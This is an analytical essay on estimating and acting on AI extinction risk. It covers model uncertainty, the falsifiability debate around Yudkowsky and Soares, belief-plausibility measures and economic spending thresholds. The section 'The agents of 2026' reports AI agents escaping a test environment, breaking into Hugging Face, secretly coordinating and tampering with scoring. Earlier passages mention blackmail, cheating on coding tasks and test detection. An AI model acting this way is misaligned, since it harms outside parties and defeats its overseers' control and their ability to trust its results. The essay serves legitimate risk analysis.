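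The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was stronger. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano considered whether it could make a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and offered three arguments, each needed only if the previous ones fail. They argued that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have left some trapped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.01³, or one in a million. But the arguments rely on some of the same physics, so the true figure is probably higher.

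*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, reports that Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure can only apply if the physics is right. Even if the chance of a hidden flaw in the physics were one in a trillion, and the chance of such a flaw leading to disaster were also one in a trillion, the probability of disaster from a flaw would be 10⁻²⁴, which is ten thousand trillion times 10⁻⁴⁰.

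Taken too far, this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. This reply doesn't work for superintelligence, because people have described ways it might kill everyone, and critics haven't refuted all of them. Physicists who doubt their theory can also check it against observations of stars struck by cosmic rays, but there is no comparable check for AI.

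### What this does to high and low estimates

Suppose LeCun had a model in which superintelligence was perfectly safe, and the model had a 90% chance of being sound. To keep his overall estimate below 0.01%, he would have to put the risk below 0.1% in the case where the model was wrong. He would need a reason from outside the model to do that.

The formula constrains very high estimates just as tightly. Suppose Yampolskiy had an argument that made extinction certain if it was sound, and that without it he would put the chance of extinction at 50%. To reach an estimate of 99.99%, he could allow only a one in 5,000 chance that the argument was flawed. Kovarik and colleagues' conditions suggest that nobody can test such an argument nearly that thoroughly.

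Moderate estimates are less sensitive to model error than extreme ones, but only if the model is reliable. If a model gives a 10% probability of extinction and has a 1% chance of being wrong, the overall probability must lie between 9.9% and 10.9%. If the model has a 50% chance of being wrong, the overall probability could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. For current models of AI catastrophe, a 50% chance of being wrong seems more realistic than 1%.

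Building a second model to estimate the reliability of the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second could be wrong too. As Ord and colleagues note, no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed. People also rely on judgement when they build a model. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* describes a simulation of AI development and international governance. If the simulation produces an outcome its builders find implausible, they reconsider the logic that produced it. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes, but it means the finished simulation can't serve as independent evidence that their intuitions were right.

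A model can still reduce a disagreement that it can't settle. Say that one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 50%, and both come to think that a model giving 5% has a 60% chance of being sound. If each keeps the old estimate for the case in which it isn't, their new figures are

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.034

and

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23.

They used to differ by a factor of 50 and now differ by a factor of about seven. If better evidence raised their trust in the model to 90%, the factor would fall to about two. The remaining difference would come entirely from what they believe would happen if the model is wrong.

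## Whether withholding a model avoids criticism

People can only bring their estimates closer together like this if they say what they believe and why. Cowen and others complain that the people most worried about AI don't do this, and that this protects them from criticism. The complaint could mean that they keep their reasoning vague on purpose so that nobody can attack it, or just that they have given nobody anything to test, whatever they intended.

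A critic who says that people withhold a model in order to avoid criticism needs evidence of how those people have behaved, such as refusing to publish their private estimates, rewriting old forecasts, or turning down bets that others in the same debate accept. A critic who says only that withholding a model has this effect can rely on the texts, but has to show that no observation before the catastrophe would count against what people worried about AI claim.

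The evidence about bets is weak. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has quoted one person's complaint that an attempt to arrange a bet with Soares on the risk from AI failed. By the same account, Christiano's attempts to bet with Yudkowsky produced only a bet about when AI would meet a challenge based on the mathematics olympiad.

However, bets on extinction are hard for anybody to arrange. In a forum discussion of an essay by Barnett and colleagues, a sceptic tried to agree one with a commenter who expects AI to transform the world by about 2035. Money is useless to the dead, so the sceptic would pay at once, and the commenter would pay back more at the end of 2034 if money still mattered. The sceptic expected investments to grow by 7.5% a year and saw a 75% chance of getting paid, so the repayment had to be at least

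1.075⁹/0.75 ≈ 2.56

times the stake. For an honest borrower who expects the same growth, that is a good deal only if the chance that money will have stopped mattering by then is above 25%. Someone who puts it at 10% would decline without evading anything. Money could also stop mattering because AI had made everyone rich, so the bet wouldn't have been a clean test of extinction anyway.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

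*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues, is the fullest recent statement of the charge. Its title refers to the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. Barnett and colleagues direct the charge at Yudkowsky and Soares's book because they think it comes closest to a canonical case for doom. They also attack the comparison between training and evolution.

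They complain that the book never lays out its premises clearly. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a story, and one of the three parts is about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter on why AIs will have the wrong goals spends about 800 words on a conversation between aliens and over 1,400 on an invented company, but by their account it contains almost no research on real AIs. They think a theory about how training shapes goals should predict something about the AIs developers have already trained, and they call one that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable", though they don't expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence.

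Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to act friendly, and then claimed that their theory had always been compatible with the new evidence. They don't decide whether the pair reinterpreted their old claims or whether those claims had always been too vague to be wrong. Only reinterpretation would suggest evasion. To show it, Barnett and colleagues would have to compare earlier statements with later ones, but the essay quotes only the book and its online appendix.

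The complaints aren't fully consistent. Barnett and colleagues write that the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If so, the theory does predict something about present AIs, and the prediction has failed. S.K., a forum user who answered the essay point by point, disputes the prediction, arguing that no existing AI could survive without people or take over the world, so an AI with hostile goals would have nothing to gain from plotting yet.

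That reply protects the theory, but it also makes good behaviour less informative. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the theory that training produces dangerous goals, and that each new generation of AIs has a 20% chance of misbehaving in some striking way if the theory is true and a 2% chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, striking misbehaviour in one generation raises the 50% to about 91%, while its absence lowers it only to about 45%. So Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably treat misbehaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence.

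They can't treat good behaviour as no evidence, though, because if striking misbehaviour would raise the estimate, its absence must lower it at least a little. Ten generations without striking misbehaviour would lower the 50% estimate to about 12%, provided each was an independent test. The tests wouldn't be independent if every generation behaved well for the reason S.K. gives.

Yudkowsky and Soares count AI misbehaviour as evidence for their view. Their online appendix lists six kinds, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok praising Hitler's ideas and calling itself "MechaHitler". They say these cases fit a theory of "alien drives" and contradict the theory that AIs are easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that all these behaviours are human, and point out that Hitler was a person. S.K. offers the counterexample of an AI that developed a persona obsessed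 with spirals, an obsession that is uncommon in humans.

Both theories are too vague for these cases to show which is right. Humans have done so many things that a theory of "human drives" could explain nearly any misbehaviour after the fact. The theory wouldn't be very reassuring either, because humans have committed genocide.

### Predicting the end without the middle

Barnett had made a similar charge earlier, in a forum comment on a MIRI announcement. He understood several people at MIRI to put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%. He argued that anyone with such a confident model should be able to make new predictions about the world before doom, so that others could judge whether the model was right. Yudkowsky's answer, as in his airport example, is that the end can be easier to predict than the steps, which Barnett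 called a cop-out.

Other participants defended the principle with examples from science. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction but have trouble even observing the short-lived substances that form along the way.

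The examples show that the principle is sometimes true, but physicists know the half-life because they have watched many such atoms. Their theory also predicts that about half the atoms in a large sample will decay in the first minute. Another participant said more generally that a correct theory of a later time needn't predict all earlier events, but nearly always predicts something about them. A climate forecast for 2100 is no help with tomorrow's weather, but it has implications for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to look for it next month.

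The most reasonable form of Barnett's demand is that Yudkowsky's theory of how training produces goals should imply something about weaker AIs. Yudkowsky doesn't have to predict when AIs will acquire each ability.

MIRI's supporters can point out that the institute predicted very powerful AI for years while many of its critics disagreed. This record favours MIRI over those critics, but it can't settle the argument with Barnett, who also expects powerful AI. One participant in a later discussion took predictions from MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, including that an AI could be charismatic and could earn money. The participant thought that they had aged well but that nothing could have falsified them. They were only about what an AI could do, so an AI without charisma would not have refuted them.

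### Evidence short of a decisive test

A claim that nobody can yet falsify may still be true. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* gives the example of atomic theory, which was unfalsifiable for most of its history because its supporters said atoms were far too small to detect. That was a weakness, but it would have been a mistake to put atoms in the same category as the spirits of nineteenth-century spiritualism. The essay recommends asking how strongly the evidence supports a theory.

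People also call claims untestable when nobody has thought of a test. A community that had always lived in a bunker would find Newton's claim that all objects attract each other strange, because they would only ever have seen things fall. But they could test it by hanging small weights from a wire, putting heavy lead balls beside them and measuring how far the wire twists, as Henry Cavendish did in the 1790s. Researchers can similarly test parts of the case for doom on today's AIs.

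Some people who replied to Barnett and colleagues objected to the demand for empirical evidence itself. One argued that the worst behaviour won't appear until AIs are very capable, so until then we have to rely on logical argument. If a person can devise a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a much more capable AI might do the same. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but logic can only show that the danger follows from certain premises, and some of those premises are empirical claims about what training does. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another response to the essay, accepts that a prediction of doom needs a theory supported by evidence. It treats the disagreement among people worried about AI as normal in a young field, and as a reason to be wary of high probabilities.

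### Premises on paper

Whatever the book's faults, people worried about AI have published their premises elsewhere. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists ten reasons. The first is that once people can build an AI that does science and engineering at a human level, AI is likely to far outperform humans immediately or very soon after. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* was a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked for a standard version of the argument with explicit premises and a conclusion. Carlsmith had already given each of his six premises a probability.

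In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) wrote out the usual argument herself, starting from the claim that any given superhuman AI is likely to pursue goals, and then listed the holes she saw in it. S.K. summarised the premises of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, chapter by chapter, in a few paragraphs. In an earlier comment, Barnett reduced MIRI's argument to four steps and called it very weak. Cowen, in a 2023 post quoted by Astral Codex Ten, warned readers about nine-part arguments built on eight new concepts from an internet forum. A few weeks after this complaint about too many premises, he asked for a model.

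All this makes it hard to believe that the worriers as a group are hiding their premises. Publishing those premises also exposed them to more precise criticism than a number alone would have allowed. For example, MIRI's *An artificially structured argument* is about AIs that can reason about the hard sciences as well as humans. A reader objected that this central term was ambiguous, and asked whether "humans" meant an average person, one of the best, or all of humanity together. A clarification to the post was promised in reply.

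But the post also concedes that people who expect ruin don't really base that expectation on a crisp deductive argument. Their estimates come from many lines of evidence, which different people weigh differently. A critic could therefore refute a published premise without changing anybody's estimate. Proponents could prevent this by saying how far their estimate would fall if a given premise were false. Unless they do, critics can't tell how refuting a premise would affect the estimate.

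Some defenders make this worse by telling critics to answer the best version of the argument. One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues considered alien preferences a distraction, because a human with the powers of a superintelligence would be dangerous too. The commenter had worked with friends to improve the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's latest book, and wished that Barnett and colleagues had done the same. Critics should answer the strongest published versions, especially if they reject the whole idea of a risk from AI, but they can't be expected to answer versions that exist only in conversation. Another commenter reasonably said that the book was the natural place to look for Yudkowsky and Soares's views.

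### The hydra

In an older forum post, a critic of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made a different complaint, that the book has no single line of argument, only a list of ways things might go wrong. If someone shows that one route to superintelligence or extinction is closed, the critic argued, another takes its place, so no amount of evidence will ever be enough.

In reply, a commenter pointed out that an aeroplane can also fail in many ways, and fixing one fault leaves the others, but nobody thinks this makes safety engineering unfalsifiable. People worried about AI complain in turn that critics ask for an example of how an AI could kill everyone, then attack its details and ignore the general claim. By one account, Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe so many scenarios because people keep assuming that only a few narrow paths lead to disaster.

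Some arithmetic helps to show who is right. If there are ten independent routes to catastrophe and each has a 3% chance, the total is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26.3%.

If a critic completely refutes one route, the estimate falls from 26.3% to 24.0%. It would be a mistake for the critic to then declare the danger over, or for a defender to keep the estimate at 26.3%. If the defender adds a new route to restore the original figure, that figure must have either left the route out or never depended on the list of routes.

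Critics can also challenge many of the scenarios at once. Nearly all of them assume that an AI will have goals that conflict with human survival and that people will fail to stop it, so evidence against either assumption would weaken most of them. The general claim is therefore open to criticism through these shared assumptions, but not through the details of Sable's plan.

### Models that can give any answer

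Someone worried about AI might decline to write a model because a model with enough adjustable settings can give any answer its builder likes. This is true of several proposed models. For example, the formula for the four ways to survive can give 0.01% or 65.6%, depending on the numbers the user enters.

The objection that a model can be adjusted to give any number is a poor reason for giving a bare number instead, because a person can choose that freely too. To get 65.6% from the formula, a person has to state publicly that each safeguard has only a 10% chance of working, and critics can then ask why the chance for oversight is so low. The objection works better against Cowen, who sometimes writes as if producing a model would make the subject scientific. A model can be tested only if its settings are fixed, by evidence or by a promise, before the results are in. Otherwise it can be adjusted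 to fit each new surprise as easily as a vague theory can.

### What sceptics have to assume

Anyone who confidently gives a low probability is also making assumptions about how people will build AI and how it will behave. Barnett and colleagues state some of their assumptions. They rely on a long middle stage in which developers notice and correct problems, and they assume that AIs trained on human text have roughly human drives.

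S.K. disputes the idea that developers will correct problems in time by citing *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, a company improves its AI step by step, but nobody can read the AI's reasoning any more, so the company doesn't notice when the AI's aims go wrong. A story can't establish that this will happen, but it shows one way developers could fail to correct a problem in time.

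Barnett and colleagues' theory is also hard to falsify. Whenever an AI misbehaves and its developers fix the problem, they can say the process is working. A failure that developers couldn't fix would count against the theory, but it might come too late for anyone to learn from it. Barnett and colleagues could make the theory easier to test by predicting how often serious misbehaviour will occur as AIs improve, and how quickly developers will notice it.

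Narayanan and Kapoor have gone further than most sceptics by making claims that evidence can count against. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they present the claim that AI is a normal technology as partly a prediction about the foreseeable future, and they make specific predictions about how well AI will do at forecasting and persuasion. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical forum post, predicts that these will be falsified, but grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

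Other sceptics offer much less support for their estimates. The one who wanted to bet put the chance that any single person or AI agent would have more power than everyone else combined within ten years below 0.001%. The sceptic's evidence was that Elon Musk's fortune equals only about 0.5% of the value of all listed companies. Somebody objected that early humans were also less powerful than the rest of nature until they quite suddenly overtook it. The sceptic then described the 0.001% as "just a guess". But a guess that low requires near certainty that AI won't gain power in a way that no billionaire ever has, and the size of Musk's fortune can't justify that certainty.

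The burden of proof should grow with a person's confidence in either direction. A sceptic who finds all the arguments for danger unconvincing has a good reason not to raise their estimate, but they still have to defend the estimate they started with. Concluding that the risk is tiny because the warnings are untestable would repeat the safe uncertainty fallacy. Barnett defended his starting estimate by citing the record of earlier technologies. That record may support a figure below 20%, but Freitas-Groff got an average of about 4% from threatening inventions, which is 4,000 times the sceptic's 0.001%.

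### What would count as evidence

Several observations could in principle favour one side before anyone builds a superintelligence:

| Observation | What it would support | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AIs break their instructions less often, even in unfamiliar situations | Developers can correct AIs step by step | The AIs may recognise that they are in a test |
| Developers train away a kind of misbehaviour, and a subtler form appears in the next model | Training teaches AIs to hide what they are doing | Better monitoring also finds more misbehaviour |
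| Researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its network and find ones nobody intended | Training does not give AIs the intended goals | Unintended goals may be harmless |
| AIs leave alone a real opportunity to gain power unnoticed | Most AIs do not seek power | It may not be safe to give them such an opportunity |

The problem in the first row is already serious, because S.K. thinks the best current AIs probably detect when someone is testing them. None of these observations would be decisive, but they would be useful if people said beforehand how much each one would change their estimates.

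### The agents of 2026

Both sides had new incidents to interpret in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents escaped the closed environment of an OpenAI cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, outside investigators found that the agents had shared discoveries and divided up the work, although they were supposed to work separately. Some of their tasks were practically impossible to complete as intended, and some agents tried to interfere with the scoring. OpenAI and other companies disclosed further incidents in the following weeks.

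In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander accepts that the test was about hacking, that OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and that it may have set up the test environment badly. He still considers the incident a textbook case of misalignment. The agents were trying to do what OpenAI had asked in a way that nobody wanted, which he writes is "how misalignment was always going to work".

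Others think the alarm is excessive. Hanania (2026), in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, compares such tests to crashing cars without seatbelts or airbags, then concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, says OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents and journalists too quickly accepted the industry's account of the agents' power. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software like a person, though it also reports that researchers are increasingly worried.

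Hanania's comparison to a crash test accounts for the missing safeguards, but a crash test happens on a closed track, whereas these agents damaged a company that had no part in the test. Higgins's criticism is compatible with Alexander's account, which also mentions the faulty restrictions. They differ over whether an AI that does this when restrictions fail is showing a dangerous tendency or just following the easiest path to a high score, though it could easily be doing both.

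At least one optimist, the economist Joshua Gans, changed his mind. He had argued that society should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) writes that this position obliged him to respond when the evidence came, and that after reading the outside investigators' analysis he thinks it has come. His case shows that optimism about AI can be open to refutation, though he had not said in advance exactly what would refute it.

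Alexander says that *AI 2027* did predict this. Early language models mostly imitated human text, which made them seem safe, but *AI 2027* argued that companies would later train them to complete tasks. That training would give the models goals based on success at the task, and they would pursue those goals in unintended ways. This is the sort of prediction about weaker AIs that Barnett and colleagues say is missing. But it came from the AI Futures Project, not from Yudkowsky and Soares, and Barnett had already said that he wouldn't call the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, unfalsifiable.

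The other side can also claim some foresight, but that AIs would cheat on tests was a fairly safe prediction for anybody to make. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most plausible future risks were ones with precedents in existing AIs, and they named reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Researchers have known about this for decades. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving toward a target but wasn't penalized for moving away, so it rode in circles.

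More significantly, the cheating caused serious harm outside the test, and OpenAI was slow to notice. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to observe problems and correct them. But Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and according to Alexander, OpenAI seems to have discovered its AI's involvement only several days later. The correction then began. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open tools for protecting software and AI agents.

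How much this should change P(doom) depends on how likely each theory made it. If an incident like this had a 60% chance under the pessimists' theory of training and a 30% chance under the optimists', the odds on the pessimists' theory should double, so someone who gave that theory a 10% chance should now give it about 18%. If the chances were 60% and 6%, they should give it about 53%. Barnett and colleagues gave no probability in their essay, and the argument that Alexander recounts from *AI 2027* describes a tendency but not how often it would lead to a break-in. Readers therefore have to choose both numbers themselves, already knowing what happened.

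## Deciding without a single agreed probability

Governments can't wait for people to agree on the probability of extinction before deciding what AI companies may do. If they have neither a model nor a probability that most people trust, they can still ask how much evidence there is on each side, and how large the risk would have to be to justify a particular measure.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

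Narayanan and Kapoor's case against basing policy on P(doom) is partly political. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They argue that a government that restricts people because of a forecast therefore owes them a reason, which it has to get from the forecaster. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because people are free to ignore them.

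Narayanan and Kapoor think explanation matters most when a policy is expensive and burdens some people more than others. For example, a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify, would make the people and companies who would benefit from them give them up because of a speculative risk. A number alone won't persuade them, and officials don't agree on what the numbers mean. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves techno-optimists.

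The principle is a strong objection to a government that cites a number without giving reasons, but it is less clear which side it favours when both have reasons. If companies are free to build superintelligence, everyone else is exposed to any risk it carries, including people who reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. Governments already require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. A defender of open development could reply that a trial can measure a medicine's side effects, whereas nobody knows how to prove that a superintelligence is safe, so the same requirement would amount to a ban. Whichever side bears the burden of proof will probably lose, and the principle alone doesn't settle which side should bear it.

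Uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader accepted this but asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. A duty to report incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face would probably meet both conditions, since companies would want to know about such incidents even if extinction were impossible.

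However, if a policy has to help even when the risk is negligible, a government can't adopt precautions whose only benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe. By that standard, nobody would buy fire insurance, because it is a waste of money if the risk of fire is negligible. To decide on such precautions, a government needs some idea of how large the risk might be.

### A die with three hidden faces

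In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes describing AI risk with more than one number. He separates randomness from ignorance. When you roll a die, randomness is not knowing which face will come up, and ignorance is not knowing what is on the faces. He thinks our uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance, which a single probability expresses badly.

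Suppose you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The one star you have seen supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief in a star. The two blank faces rule out 2/6, which leaves 4/6, which he calls the Plausibility of a star. If you have to give a single probability, you might assume that the hidden faces resemble the ones you have seen and say 1/3.

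Lohn writes an assessment as three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for an outcome (C, for catastrophe), the evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C,

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N,

and he converts the assessment into a probability with

p = C/(C + N).

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, so the last formula gives 1/3. Ignorance shrinks as you turn over the hidden faces, and once you have seen all six, Belief, Plausibility and probability are equal.

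Unlike ordinary probabilities, Belief in guilt and Belief in innocence don't have to add up to 100%. In Lohn's example, Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury should have 80% Belief in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have accused the right man.

### Different meanings of 25%

Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of people concerned about AI put the risk of catastrophe at 25%. That figure could describe very different states of knowledge:

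| What the person might mean | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know a lot, and most of it counts against catastrophe" | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "I know almost nothing, and most of it counts against catastrophe" | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| "I have some evidence for catastrophe and none against it" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

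The first two rows both give a probability of 25% by Lohn's formula. A policymaker who heard the first might prepare for a known risk, and one who heard the second might pay for research before doing anything else. In the third row, the person has called a Belief a "probability".

The sceptics in the same study put the risk at 0.1%, 250 times lower than the concerned group's estimate. Lohn shows that the two groups could still have the same Belief. If the sceptics' three numbers were 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and the concerned group's were 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998, they would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it and how much they don't know. In practice, their Beliefs probably differed too. Lohn infers this from the groups' reasons: the concerned group gave weight to cases of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent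 ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

His remedy requires only that policymakers ask two more questions when an expert gives a probability: how strong is the evidence for the outcome, and how strong is the evidence against it? If an expert says 25% and then admits to having almost no evidence either way, policymakers learn how little evidence is behind the estimate, which they couldn't tell from the number alone.

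But estimates of Belief and Plausibility are still judgements, and Lohn concedes that asking for them is another attempt "to quantify the unknowable". Nobody can count the possibilities for AI as they could count the faces of a die, so the difference between an ignorance of 0.996 and one of 0.9 may mean very little.

The conversion to a probability also depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. In the third row of the table, the formula gives 0.25/(0.25 + 0), or 100%, and it would still give 100% if the evidence for catastrophe were only 0.001. This happens because the formula leaves ignorance out. A footnote in the brief describes ignorance as equivalent to starting from a probability of 50%. Somebody who instead starts from 1%, and thinks the evidence favours safety by three to one, arrives at odds of

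1/99 × 1/3 = 1/297,

or a probability of about 0.3%. Starting from 50%, the same evidence gives 25%. Total ignorance is no reason to begin at 50%, so the quarrel over starting points remains.

Another difficulty arises when several experts give their views. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each assessment is ignorance, and the experts have independent evidence, their combined Belief is

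1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32.

If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the standard rule for combining them (Dempster's rule) throws out the cases in which they contradict each other and gives

(0.15 × 0.20)/(0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) = 0.042.

Another rule treats the contradictions as ignorance, and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. The same two experts can therefore support a Belief of 32% or 3%, depending on the rule. Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, but people who study AI risk have mostly read the same papers. Lohn recommends a form of averaging for experts whose evidence overlaps in this way.

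### Giving a range

A more familiar way to admit ignorance is to give a range of probabilities. The die's hidden faces have between zero and three stars, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, which are also the Belief and Plausibility. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility don't always match a range of probabilities, because combining experts who contradict each other can produce values that aren't limits on any probability.

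A forecaster can also say how likely each value in the range is, as *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* does with its 5,000 simulated answers. This gives readers more information than a range alone, but Lohn objects that it forces people to choose a shape for the distribution, usually without much reason to prefer one. If each hidden face of the die has a 50% chance of having a star, the average chance of rolling a star is 5/12, but nobody has told you that the die was made that way.

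A bare range avoids the invented detail but is often less useful as a result. It settles whether a government should take a measure only if the measure is worth taking at every probability in the range or at none of them. A range from 0.1% to 99.7%, as in the second row of the table, will contain probabilities that justify almost any measure and others that rule it out. Lohn suggests that high Plausibility might motivate more aggressive policies, but a government can't always assume the worst. Plausibility is high for every danger that nobody has investigated, including an alien invasion, and a government can't prepare for all of them.

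### How high is high enough?

Instead of estimating the probability and then choosing a policy, a government can start with the policy and ask how high the probability would have to be to justify it. Suppose a measure costs c per person and removes a fraction r of the risk, and the government values the loss of a life at L. Counting only the people now alive, the measure is worth taking if the probability of extinction is above

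p* = c/(rL).

Suppose the measure costs $1,000 per person and a life is worth $10 million, roughly what American agencies assume. If the measure removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold p* is 0.1%. If it removes a hundredth, the threshold is 1%, and if it removes a thousandth, the threshold is 10%.

People can agree about a measure like this even when their estimates of P(doom) differ widely. Bengio, at 20%, should support it in all three cases, and LeCun, at less than 0.01%, should oppose it in all three. Someone at 5% should support it unless it removes only a thousandth of the risk, and wouldn't have to decide whether the right figure is 3% or 8%. The method also partly meets the demand for justification, because a government can publish the cost, the value of a life and the expected effect, and citizens can compare the threshold with their own estimates, though it won't satisfy people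 whose estimates are below the threshold.

### Paying to reduce the risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones works out a much more detailed version in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

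In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which there is a single chance of extinction. If they spend x in each period, that chance is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk if they spend nothing, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how effective the money is. In the main example, δ₀ is 1% and φ is a half, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones gets this result without counting the welfare of future generations.

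The key assumption is how effective the money is, and he has no measurements of that. His approximate rule is to spend nothing if

ξT × φδ₀V < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 120 after discounting. In the main example, the left side is

0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 3,

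so spending is worthwhile. If the money were a fifth as effective, the left side would be 0.6, and the best amount to spend would be nothing. In terms of thresholds, the first case calls for spending if the risk is above about 0.33%, and the second only if it is above about 1.7%. Someone who is certain that the risk is exactly 1% still can't tell whether to spend a large part of national income or none of it.

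Jones deals with this by running the model ten million times with different settings. On average, the best level of spending is 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%. These percentages depend on his treating every level of effectiveness, from useless to almost completely effective, as equally likely, so they don't measure how likely the spending is to be worthwhile. He seems well aware of the limits, since Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying that he can't give the exact right number. His results still show that a risk of about 1% would justify spending very large sums if the spending reduced the risk reasonably well.

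### Accepting risk for faster growth

Jones assumes that somebody will build the AI anyway. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a revised version of a 2025 paper, ask whether a planner acting for humanity should want it at all. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, it grows by 30% a year, but there is a probability p that everyone dies at once. If W₀ is the total value of the first future and W₁ the value of the second when people survive, the planner is indifferent when (1 − p)W₁ = W₀. The largest acceptable risk is therefore

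p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

The answer depends mainly on how quickly people stop benefiting from extra consumption, which economists describe with a number called risk aversion. If it is 1, multiplying consumption by 100 always adds the same amount of well-being. If it is 1.5, the well-being from consuming C times the minimum needed to survive is

u(C) = 2(1 − 1/√C),

which never reaches 2 however rich people become. Going from 100 times the minimum to 10,000 times then raises well-being only from 1.8 to 1.98, and it would be foolish to risk everyone's life for that.

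Growiec and Prettner find that the planner should accept a risk of at most 0.28% if risk aversion is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. The limit is about 45% at a risk aversion of 1 and about 0.001% at 2. They prefer 1.5 because most studies of individual behaviour find values above 1. But these studies mostly measure how people treat ordinary changes in their income, and Growiec and Prettner warn that it isn't obvious how such choices relate to the willingness to risk extinction.

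Another assumption affects the 0.28% almost as much. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the value of a future works out as

W = 2/ρ − 2/(√C₀ × (ρ + g/2)),

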